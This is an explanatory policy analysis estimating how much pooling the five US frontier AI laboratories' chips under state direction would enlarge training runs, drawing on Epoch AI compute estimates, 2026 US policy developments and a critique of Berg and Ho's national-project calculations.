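# Would pooling the frontier AI laboratories' compute under state direction allow larger training runs sooner?

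## The proposal and the quantities needed to judge it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Five companies train most of those that come from the United States and its allies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Here, "frontier developer" means one of these five. Each trains on chips that it owns or rents from cloud providers and guards its methods from the others.

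Since 2024 several writers and one congressional commission have called for, or predicted, a national project to build advanced AI, in some versions by merging the frontier laboratories. Part of the appeal is that five firms have more chips together than any one of them has alone, so a joint project could perhaps train a larger model than any of them could, or train a model of a given size earlier. Pooling means putting several developers' chips under common direction so that they can be used for one project, whoever owns the chips. Nationalization means that the state takes ownership or full control of a developer. A government can pool chips without nationalizing any firm, and nationalizing a firm does not by itself give it more chips.

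### How a training run uses chips

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters, which together turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Engineers start with random parameters and run text through the model. They measure how far off its predictions are, calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and adjust all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. Repeating this over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) is called pre-training. Engineers then usually train the model further on tasks that a program or a person can score, such as math problems and coding exercises.

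Researchers count this arithmetic in FLOP, single operations on numbers held in a computer. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Training such a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a total known as its training compute. This is close to the threshold in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill that defines an "advanced" system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

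Developers have made runs larger because the results have been fairly predictable. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its parameters, training data and training compute grow together. Returns diminish, because each further cut of the same proportion requires multiplying the compute again. But a firm could roughly forecast how much a bigger run would reduce error before paying for it, and models with lower error tended to perform better on useful tasks.

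The standard yardstick for chips is Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at a precision common in training. Developers own several generations of chips from several makers, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents: a chip with twice the H100's peak speed counts as two. No training run reaches peak speed, because chips sit idle while data arrive from memory or from other chips, and because machines fail. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run actually achieves. This gives the basic formula:

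training compute = number of H100-equivalents × 10^15 FLOP per second × utilization × seconds of training

As a round-number illustration, 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilization perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. A training run on them would pass the bill's 10^26 threshold in about 29 days and reach about 3 × 10^26 in 90 days.

A developer's compute stock, meaning all the AI chips it can use at a given time, is considerably larger than the compute it uses for any one training run. Some chips do inference, which means running finished models for users, and others are experiment compute, used for trial runs and research. Only the rest are free for a final run, the one that produces a released model. Adding up five firms' stocks therefore overstates the compute free for a pooled training run, because the total includes chips that are serving users.

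The result of a training run also depends on the efficiency of the training methods. If a developer finds a method that reaches the same performance with a third of the FLOP, a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP with that method performs as well as a run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP with the old one. Researchers call the larger figure effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods relative to some fixed earlier method. Pooling chips raises training compute, and sharing secrets between developers might raise efficiency. A government could in principle arrange either without the other.

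### Four arrangements under one name

People who call for a "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the American program that built the first atomic bombs, can mean quite different things, and the differences affect how many chips one training run could use.

A merger of all the developers puts their chips, staff and trade secrets in one organization. Only this arrangement combines all three, and it ends competition among the firms entirely.

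The government could instead close all but one developer. This would also end competition, but the remaining developer would gain no chips unless the government also gave it the closed firms' machines and rental contracts. The closed firms' researchers could join the remaining developer, move abroad or leave the field, and it would learn those firms' methods mainly through the people it hired.

A government could also order or pay each firm to set aside part of its chips for a shared run, while letting the firms keep their owners, their products and the rest of their research. How much larger a run this would allow depends on how many chips each firm contributes and on whether engineers can make one run work on machines in different places.

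State funding does not pool rival laboratories' compute if they stay separate. The clearest current example is the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department-led effort to speed up scientific research with AI. Federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to it across 278 projects by July 2026 (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have since pledged more than $2.4 billion of their own (Mother Jones, *Trump calls on AI to speed up science*, 2026). This money may buy more computing for science, but it doesn't combine different developers' chips in one training run.

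### Where the proposal comes from

The best-known version of the proposal is *IV. The Project* (2024), a chapter in a series of essays on the future of AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. The leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than to literal nationalization, perhaps a joint venture between cloud providers, AI laboratories and the government.

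His reasons were mostly about things other than the size of training runs. He thought that private firms could not keep their models safe from Chinese espionage, and that this alone nearly settled the matter. He also argued that no chief executive should have sole command of a decisive weapon, and that competing firms would find it hard to slow down when safety required it. When he discussed compute, he mostly meant new construction, including a trillion-dollar cluster and a wartime economy making hundreds of millions of GPUs (chips such as the H100). He said much less about combining the chips that firms already held, though he did write that the Western effort should "use every GPU we can find". He also argued that a merged project could give up some of its lead to improve safety, so it is not clear that he would want it to use its chips for a larger run sooner at every stage.

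Aschenbrenner presented all this as a forecast rather than a recommendation, though much of the chapter reads as advocacy. He conceded that the government would be late and clumsy, and pointed to the original Manhattan Project, which the physicist Leo Szilard thought official slowness had delayed by at least a year.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a similar idea at the top of its annual recommendations. The Washington Times (2024) quoted its call for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. Despite the name, the proposed measures look much more like ordinary defense procurement. The Commission wanted the executive branch to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI projects a "DX rating",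 according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. This is the highest priority in the US defense supply system, and suppliers must fill orders that carry it first. The rating could move a project to the front of the queue for new chips, but it would not merge companies, and neither outlet describes a measure that would.

The most careful discussion of whether one project would actually be faster came a few weeks later, from Rose Hadshar, Tom Davidson and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Forethought is a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, and the authors label the piece a rough research note. They accept that, at first sight, "amalgamating all western compute would speed up AGI development". Then they list what might cancel the gain:

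- A single project would probably be more bureaucratic.
- Fewer projects could mean less innovation.
- China might try to slow the United States down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from.

China might also centralize its own effort in reply. That could wipe out the lead the American project was supposed to create, even though it would not slow the project itself. The three write that "it's not obvious how they net out" about the whole set of effects, and they don't estimate the size of any of them in the passage.

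They tentatively conclude that centralization is "probably net bad", mainly because of the danger of concentrating so much power in one project. Speed plays a small part in that conclusion. Someone could accept their argument about power and still want to know how large the compute gain would be, which they list among their open uncertainties.

### Where US policy stands in late 2026

None of the tasks announced for the Super Intelligence Force, the body whose name sounds most like a national project, involves directing private chips or merging firms. President Trump announced the force on October 4, 2026, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead and will consult consumers, religious organizations,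 infrastructure providers and AI companies, among others. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

The task force's work since then has also concerned oversight of separate firms, and that oversight is voluntary. On December 3 it met SpaceX (the parent company of xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the AI safety accord that industry leaders had signed with Trump in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. The Justice Department has a separate, similarly named Super Intelligence Task Force, which deals with foreign interference and fraud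 (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

A national security memorandum from June 2026 bears more directly on chips. It directs White House officials to plan for the government's own access to advanced computing, including new high-security facilities, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. That would add computing for government use and leave the developers' chips where they are.

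In Congress, the word "nationalization" does appear. The Senate bill with the 10^26 threshold, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department test advanced models and draw up options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The stated purpose of those options is "preventing or managing" the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Nothing in the text concerns larger training runs. In mid-2026 LegiSletter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, still showed its referral to committee on the day of introduction as the latest action. A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn contains the same phrase, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

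Other proposals go further toward restraint. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily halt some advanced development. It remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), arguing that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction. Trump has shown interest in a partial public stake in the firms. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and want new guardrails, as Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported, so there is little enthusiasm in Congress for building a bigger model faster.

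Pooling may happen without a law that mentions it. The Cairo Review judges that the United States is not close to formal nationalization and expects a gradual escalation from reporting and testing, to conditions on training and release, and then to "government-directed capacity allocation" and priority access to hardware and power. That last stage would allow a shared training run on chips that private companies still own.

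### Four quantities that decide the answer

The pooling factor is the pooled compute stock divided by the largest single developer's stock. If five firms held 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units of chips, the factor would be 30 ÷ 10 = 3. The maximum for five firms is 5, when all hold equal stocks, and the factor would be close to 1 if one firm held nearly all the chips. The divisor is the largest firm's stock because that firm could train the biggest model without government help.

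The size of a run also depends on the share of the chips it can use and how well it uses them. Suppose the pooled stock is 3 times the leading developer's, and that developer would have put 20% of its stock into a final run at 40% utilization. The project puts in 40% of its stock but manages only 30% utilization, because its chips are of different types and far apart. For runs of equal length, the project's run is 3 × (40 ÷ 20) × (30 ÷ 40) = 4.5 times as large. But the leading developer could also have doubled its share without pooling, by serving fewer users or running fewer experiments. Compared with that larger run, the project's is only 2.25 times as large.

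Developers care about what a model can do, and a training run several times larger may improve that greatly or only modestly. The gain depends on whether the project combines the firms' methods as well as their chips, since combining methods would raise effective compute further.

Finally, pooling may change how fast chip stocks grow and training methods improve afterwards. If the leading developer doubles its stock of chips every year, it will triple it on its own in about 19 months, so tripling it through pooling gains only 19 months. If pooling also scares off investors or slows decisions, the project's stock might grow by only 50% a year while the developer's would have kept doubling. The project's advantage would then disappear in a little under four years, and after that it would have fewer chips than the developer would have had alone. A state willing to spend heavily could instead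 make the stock grow faster, and the research institute Epoch AI has estimated how large a training run an American national project could reach. Similarly, a project that starts with more chips but improves its training methods more slowly can fall behind in effective compute even while it still has more chips.

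## How many chips the five leading developers hold

At the end of 2025, the five frontier developers together could use about 3.5 times as many chips as the largest of them could alone. This ratio, the pooling factor, is an estimate because no developer publishes a full count of its chips. The best public figures first appeared in Epoch AI's May newsletter *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which describes them as tentative. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave revised figures, with ranges, in September.

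Both sets describe the end of 2025 and count rented chips as well as owned ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts chips to H100-equivalents by their peak 8-bit arithmetic performance, so one TPUv7, an AI chip that Google designed for itself, counts as about 2.3. The conversion ignores differences in memory and software, but Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, the use that matters for a pooled run.

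### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI is the easiest to count because it has disclosed how much electric power its data centers can draw, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert power into chips. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch assumes that the chips it added each year had the same mix of types as Nvidia's sales. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of about 2.5 H100s. One megawatt can therefore run roughly 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to do the work of 1,210 H100s. OpenAI's mix averages around 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so its 1,900 megawatts could run about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the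 end of 2025.

The main doubt is whether OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts covers only the computing equipment or the whole building, including cooling. If it covers the building, OpenAI's count falls to just over 1 million. Epoch puts the chance of this at 10%, partly because a separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025 gives 1.64 million, close to the estimate based on power.

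The evidence for Anthropic is weaker, since the key number comes from a competitor. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Anthropic also uses a mix of Nvidia chips, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2, which is less power-efficient than Nvidia's Blackwell. Epoch put Anthropic's total at "1 million or more" H100-equivalents in May and at 1.19 million in September.

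Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Anthropic rented many more chips elsewhere from Amazon and Google, so a total above 1 million is believable. But Anthropic reportedly spent only $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% of what OpenAI spent, while the memo's estimate of its power is roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests that Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, or that its chips were cheaper. If its chip count were also 42% of OpenAI's, it would have had only about 0.7 million, and the pooling factor would be about 3.3.

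xAI's figure is the firmest of the five. It ran most of its models on two data centers near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, whose chip counts its parent company SpaceX has largely disclosed. Together they held about 550,000 H100-equivalents, and smaller sites and rented capacity bring the total to between 0.6 and 0.7 million. (SpaceX now calls the laboratory SpaceXAI.)

### Google DeepMind and Meta

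For these two, Epoch can estimate fairly well how many chips the parent companies own, but neither company discloses how many its AI laboratory gets.

Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total and more than any other company. If chips take three months to install, about 4 million of these were running. Google has said that around half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outside customers, including Anthropic. Cloud also runs Google's Gemini models for business customers, so part of that half belongs to DeepMind. The other half covers DeepMind's research and consumer products, but also advertising, search and translation. In September, Epoch guessed that DeepMind had 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, or 46% overall. It also assumed slower installation than in May, with about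 3.4 million H100-equivalents running. This gives DeepMind about 1.6 million, compared with somewhat under 2 million by the May method.

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Many of them run the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users. In mid-2025, analysts estimated that Meta divided its chips about evenly between this work and frontier AI. Meta later spent heavily to hire researchers for its laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and promised them more chips, which could have shifted the balance toward frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates the laboratory's share at just over half, a figure it calls "pretty rough". Subtracting chips that Meta had not yet installed and adding a small amount of rented capacity gives the laboratory about 1 million H100-equivalents.

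Even estimates of chip sales, which are easier to track, can contain large errors. In March 2026 Epoch cut its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips in existence from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, after Amazon disclosed its own figures (Epoch AI's *Changelog*). Each Trainium2 is worth about two-thirds of an H100, so the correction removed some 700,000 H100-equivalents from the estimated world total, more than xAI's entire stock.

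### The division

The table gives both sets of estimates in millions of H100-equivalents. The May figure is 47% of 4 million for DeepMind, half of 2.3 million for Meta, and the midpoint of the estimated range for xAI.

| Developer | May 2026 | September 2026 (median) | September 2026 (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | about 1.9 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
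| Anthropic | 1 or more | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta | about 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| xAI | about 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Total | about 6.4 | 6.13 | |
| Total ÷ largest | about 3.4 | 3.5 | |

It isn't clear which developer was largest. DeepMind leads by the May method and OpenAI by the September medians, and the ranges for the two overlap heavily. The factor comes out between 3 and 4 either way.

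The estimate for each firm is very uncertain, but much of that uncertainty cancels when the total is divided by the largest firm's holding. If DeepMind were at the top of its range and the other four at the bottom of theirs, the ratio would be 2.3. If OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta each had 1.25 million chips and xAI were at the top of its range, it would be 4.6. Both combinations are very unlikely. With five firms the ratio cannot exceed 5, so a factor of ten is impossible.

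A final run could not have used the whole total, since inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

### Pooling more than five firms' chips

A government that wanted ten times as many chips as the leading developer has would need to get many of them from owners other than the frontier developers, and it has few of its own to add. Epoch AI found that the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, because companies built new clusters much faster than governments and universities did.

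The largest owners are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates they held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. By then chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Assuming installation took three months, about 16 million of these were running. If the five owners held 71% of the running chips, they had 11.4 million, or 6.5 times OpenAI's stock.

Other American companies own chips too, including SpaceX and the AI cloud company CoreWeave, so the total for all US firms is higher. It can be at most the world total minus China's. Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to New York Times figures relayed by chipbriefing, in *Weekly*. That leaves 14.8 million, a factor of 8.5, which still includes chips with European, Gulf and other Asian owners.

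| Pool at the end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | Pooling factor |
|---|---|---|
| The five frontier developers | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| The five largest US owners | 11.4 | 6.5 |
| All owners outside China | 14.8 | 8.5 |
| Every running AI chip in the world | 16 | 9.2 |

Ten times OpenAI's stock would have been 17.4 million H100-equivalents, more than all the AI chips then running worldwide. The world total was 11.5 times OpenAI's stock if it includes chips that customers had bought but not yet installed, but those chips could not yet be used for training. If installation took six months, only about 12 million H100-equivalents were running, or 6.9 times OpenAI's stock.

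The five frontier developers used about 38% of the 16 million. Epoch doesn't break down the rest, but it names smaller language-model companies, people running freely downloadable models, image and video generators, biology and robotics research, and recommender systems. Some of these would be costly to switch off. Meta earns over $200 billion a year from advertising and credits its AI recommendations with much of a 30% rise in the time people spend on Instagram videos. A government could order Meta to hand over those chips, but Meta would presumably want compensation for the lost revenue. Companies that rent chips from Amazon or Microsoft also have contracts for them.

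Google could in principle give DeepMind all 4 million of the chips it had running, by turning away cloud customers and shutting down other services. A pool of every AI chip running in the world would be only four times as large. Google has strong commercial reasons not to do this, but a state project would have to overcome the same reasons to get those chips.

Berg and Ho (2025) give a somewhat higher figure for pooling in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Epoch's study of a national project. They write in a footnote that consolidating resources would multiply the largest project's compute by "4-5 times", but they don't show how they got this estimate. It was probably for a wider pool than the five developers, because elsewhere in the post they count the Nvidia hardware held by US companies in general, though they leave out Google's TPUs. By Epoch's later figures for the end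 of 2025, a factor of 4 to 5 would need 7.0 to 8.7 million H100-equivalents, which is the five developers' whole stock plus another 0.8 to 2.6 million from other American owners. That is plausible for a project that also took over some of the cloud companies' spare capacity, but too high for merging the laboratories alone.

### Owned chips and rented chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025. Epoch AI therefore keeps two sets of figures. *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip as the cloud company's, while the figures for users count it as the laboratory's.

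The Indiana campus appears in both sets, once as Amazon's and once as Anthropic's, so adding the laboratories' chips to the cloud companies' chips would count it twice. The same is true of most of what OpenAI rents. Adding OpenAI's 1.74 million chips and Anthropic's 1.19 million to the 11.4 million owned by the five largest US owners gives 14.3 million, and a pooling factor of 8.2 instead of the correct 6.5. Using only one kind of count avoids this error. The right count is the chips laboratories use for a merger of laboratories, and the chips companies own for a state takeover of all the hardware in the country.

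The distinction also affects what a government would get if it took control of a laboratory. Taking over OpenAI would give it OpenAI's rental contracts, but the chips would still belong to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. The government would also not gain control of some of the chips that run the laboratory's models. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, using perhaps a quarter as much compute as OpenAI controls, and OpenAI can't move those chips to research. Epoch probably leaves them out of OpenAI's total. It does count such chips for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for them, and they make up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute.

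Leases between the developers also complicate the count. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, from SpaceX, along with part of Colossus 2. The deal moves chips from one row of the table to another but leaves the total unchanged.

### Why the factor may shrink after 2025

The pooling factor is the sum of the developers' chip stocks, each written as a fraction of the largest. For the end of 2025, the September medians give 1 for OpenAI, 0.91 for DeepMind, 0.68 for Anthropic, 0.57 for Meta and 0.35 for xAI, for a pooling factor of 3.5. If the leader's stock grows faster than the others', their fractions fall, and so does the pooling factor.

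The gap among the five developers hardly widened in 2025. Epoch's figures for the end of 2024 are rougher, but they also put the five's combined compute at about 3.5 times that of the largest, probably DeepMind with 420,000 H100-equivalents. Over the next year Anthropic's compute grew almost sixfold, OpenAI's about 4.5 times, Meta's 4 times, DeepMind's 3.8 times and xAI's threefold. The world's total stock only tripled. Measured by chips sold, the whole world had about 17 times OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 and 11.5 times a year later. The longer a government waits, therefore, the less it gains by seizing every chip, while the gain from merging the five stays about the same.

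OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be pulling away from the others in 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing this year, three times its 2025 bill. Anthropic was expected to spend about $6 billion in the second quarter alone, almost as much as in all of 2025. The Indiana campus grew by about 200,000 H100-equivalents in the first half of the year. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that each company will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and expects this to mean another year of roughly fourfold growth in chips. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, the chipmaker Broadcom has joined with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028.

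If OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their stocks each year from the end of 2025 while DeepMind, Meta and xAI triple theirs, the pooling factor falls to 3.1 at the end of 2026, 2.7 at the end of 2027 and 2.5 at the end of 2028. It would eventually approach 1.7, as the other three developers' share of the total became negligible. The factor would be higher if Anthropic caught up with OpenAI, because two equal leaders give a factor of at least 2 however small the others become. If Anthropic had drawn level by the end of 2026 and the other three had tripled their stocks, the factor would be about 3.4.

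If OpenAI kept expanding its chip stock fourfold a year, it would take about 11 months to reach 6.1 million H100-equivalents, the combined stock of all five developers at the end of 2025. A merger at the end of 2025 would have given the project less than a year's head start in chips over OpenAI alone.

The leading developers' share of the world's compute can't keep rising indefinitely. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years. After that they could only grow as fast as chipmakers increase production. Sales of new computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, well below the leading developers' fourfold annual growth.

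Google could also prove the forecast wrong. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That was twice as many as in the second quarter and more than OpenAI's entire stock at the end of 2025. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs this year, so not all of these will go to DeepMind. But if Google keeps most of them for DeepMind, DeepMind could have more chips than OpenAI by the end of 2026. The factor would then depend on how far DeepMind gets ahead of the other four developers.

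## Epoch AI's estimate of an American national project

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated that the United States could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 if it spent on AI as it once did on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo Moon program. That is 500 times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 3, then the largest known run at about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and almost 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. An earlier Epoch AI study had found that firms could reach the same size around 2030 if runs kept growing fourfold a year, so the project would gain about two years.

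Epoch AI defines a national project as one that the government starts, that consolidates private firms' AI resources, and that spends about the same share of gross domestic product (GDP) as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. Epoch AI assumes the project would have money and political support, and examines whether there would be enough chips and electricity. It neither recommends nor predicts such a project. It estimates the number of chips in two ways, from a budget and from Nvidia's projected sales.

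### From a budget to a training run

At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP a year, which would be about $122 billion today. Apollo reached 0.8%, or about $244 billion. Berg and Ho assume that the government spends the Apollo figure every year for three years.

They set aside a fifth of the money for costs other than hardware, which leaves $195 billion a year for chips. In 2025 a dollar bought about 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, equivalent to paying $45,000 for an H100. They expect this to improve by 30% a year, so the same budget buys 1.3 times as much in the second year and 1.69 times as much in the third:

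$195 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP per second

Epoch AI estimates that the project would have about 17 million H100-equivalents. It assumes that the project trains with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, twice as fast as 16-bit ones. At 40% utilization for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the training run would use 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

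The arithmetic is correct, but the run would be hard to finish by the end of 2027. Purchases in the third year make up 42% of the chips, and a 100-day run that ends in December 2027 has to start in September, before the last of those chips arrive. With only the first two years' chips, the run would be about 7 × 10^28 FLOP. The forecast is more plausible for a run that starts at the end of 2027. A budget on the scale of the Manhattan Project, half of Apollo's, would give about 6 × 10^28 FLOP even with all three years' chips.

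### From Nvidia's sales to a training run

The other method projects how many chips American buyers would purchase from Nvidia anyway, regardless of the government's budget. Berg and Ho estimate that the United States already had $99 billion worth of AI hardware in mid-2025, after depreciation. They extend the trend in Nvidia's revenue, assume that the American share stays the same, and project purchases averaging about $230 billion a year. The existing hardware and projected purchases add up to 27 million H100-equivalents. The estimate excludes Google's TPUs, which made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024.

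They then say that a 100-day run on these chips would reach about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, but their other assumptions give a lower figure. At 40% utilization, the total is 27 million chips × 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP. Reaching 3 × 10^29 would take about 65% utilization. In Epoch AI's later study *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, utilization in notable training runs ranges from 17% to 55%. Berg and Ho don't show their calculation, so the reason for the difference isn't clear.

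| | Budget method | Sales method |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (million H100-equivalents) | 17 | 27 |
| Run as published (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10^29 | 3 × 10^29 |
| Run recomputed at 40% utilization (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10^29 | 1.9 × 10^29 |

The remaining gap comes from the number of chips. The sales method counts more chips because it includes hardware that companies had already installed and has a lower cost per chip. That cost is $24,000 to $29,000 per H100-equivalent, depending on whether the $230 billion includes buildings and other costs, while the budget method implies an average of about $34,000. The headline figure of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is close to the corrected result of the sales method and about 70% above that of the budget method.

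### What consolidation contributes

Most of the 500-fold increase over Grok 3 comes from spending on more and better chips, and much of that spending would happen without a national project. If the largest training run kept growing fourfold a year after Grok 3's release in February 2025, it would reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 50 times Grok 3's compute. The project would add the remaining factor of ten.

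Berg and Ho attribute a factor of 4 to 5 to consolidation. The remaining factor of a little over two is about what one would expect if, as they assume, the project puts all its chips into one run. If the largest firm held 27 million ÷ 4.5 = 6 million chips, it would need only about half of them for a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP. It could double its run without a merger by using the other half, but it would have to stop serving customers and running experiments for 100 days.

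Berg and Ho write that consolidation alone "would likely move scaling about a year counterfactually forward". This fits their other numbers, since a factor of 4 to 5 is slightly more than one year of fourfold growth. At the same growth rate, the pooling factor of 3.5 for the five frontier developers would equal about 11 months of growth.

The full two-year lead also depends on how fast training compute would grow without a project. Epoch AI now estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. At fivefold growth, the largest run would reach about 4 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2027 without a project, and the project's lead would shrink to about one year.

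Berg and Ho point out that an Apollo-sized budget is in line with the trend in Nvidia's sales to American companies. Private buyers were therefore already on course to spend that much, and a government that spent it instead of them would mainly change who controlled the chips. To get more chips than the trend would supply, the government would have to spend in addition to what private firms spend.

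### How much electricity the run would need

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City's average of 5.7. They start from a server with eight H100s, which draws 10,200 watts, and add 10% for cooling and other building needs. They assume that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year. Then they multiply the total by 0.4 because the chips run at 40% utilization.

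That last step is a mistake, because a chip waiting for data still draws much of its power. The later Epoch AI study assumes that Google's TPU servers are rated at 1.3 times their measured average power, which means they draw about 77% of their rated power in use. The power supply must also cover moments when all the chips are heavily loaded at once. Without the factor of 0.4, Berg and Ho's other assumptions give 18.5 gigawatts.

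Other figures support the higher number. Dividing 7.4 gigawatts among 27 million H100-equivalents gives 274 watts each, but an H100 is rated at 700 watts before counting its server. Even a GB200 needs over 800 watts per H100-equivalent, including its share of the data center's power. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's AI chips, then 15 million H100-equivalents, required over 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* states that its power figures cover only the chips' rated draw and that a whole data center uses roughly twice as much.

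The later study also gets a much smaller run out of more power. Its 10 gigawatts supply about 51,000 racks of GB200 chips, or 9.3 million H100-equivalents, which perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. Per gigawatt, Berg and Ho's run is 5.2 times as large, even after correcting it to 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP. Four differences explain the whole gap:

| Difference in assumptions | Effect on FLOP per gigawatt |
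|---|---|
| Berg and Ho multiply the power by 0.4 | × 2.5 |
| They add 10% for cooling and other equipment; Epoch's later study adds about 49% | × 1.35 |
| They assume 40% utilization; the later study assumes 30% | × 1.33 |
| They assume future chips; the later study uses the GB200 | × 1.17 |
| All four together | × 5.2 |

The factor of 2.5 is the only error, and it accounts for more than half of the gap when measured in doublings. The other differences are matters of judgment. Berg and Ho's allowance for cooling looks a little low and the later one a little high, since the earlier Epoch AI study put the overhead of AI data centers at about 20%. The better chips are a reasonable assumption for a project that buys hardware until 2027.

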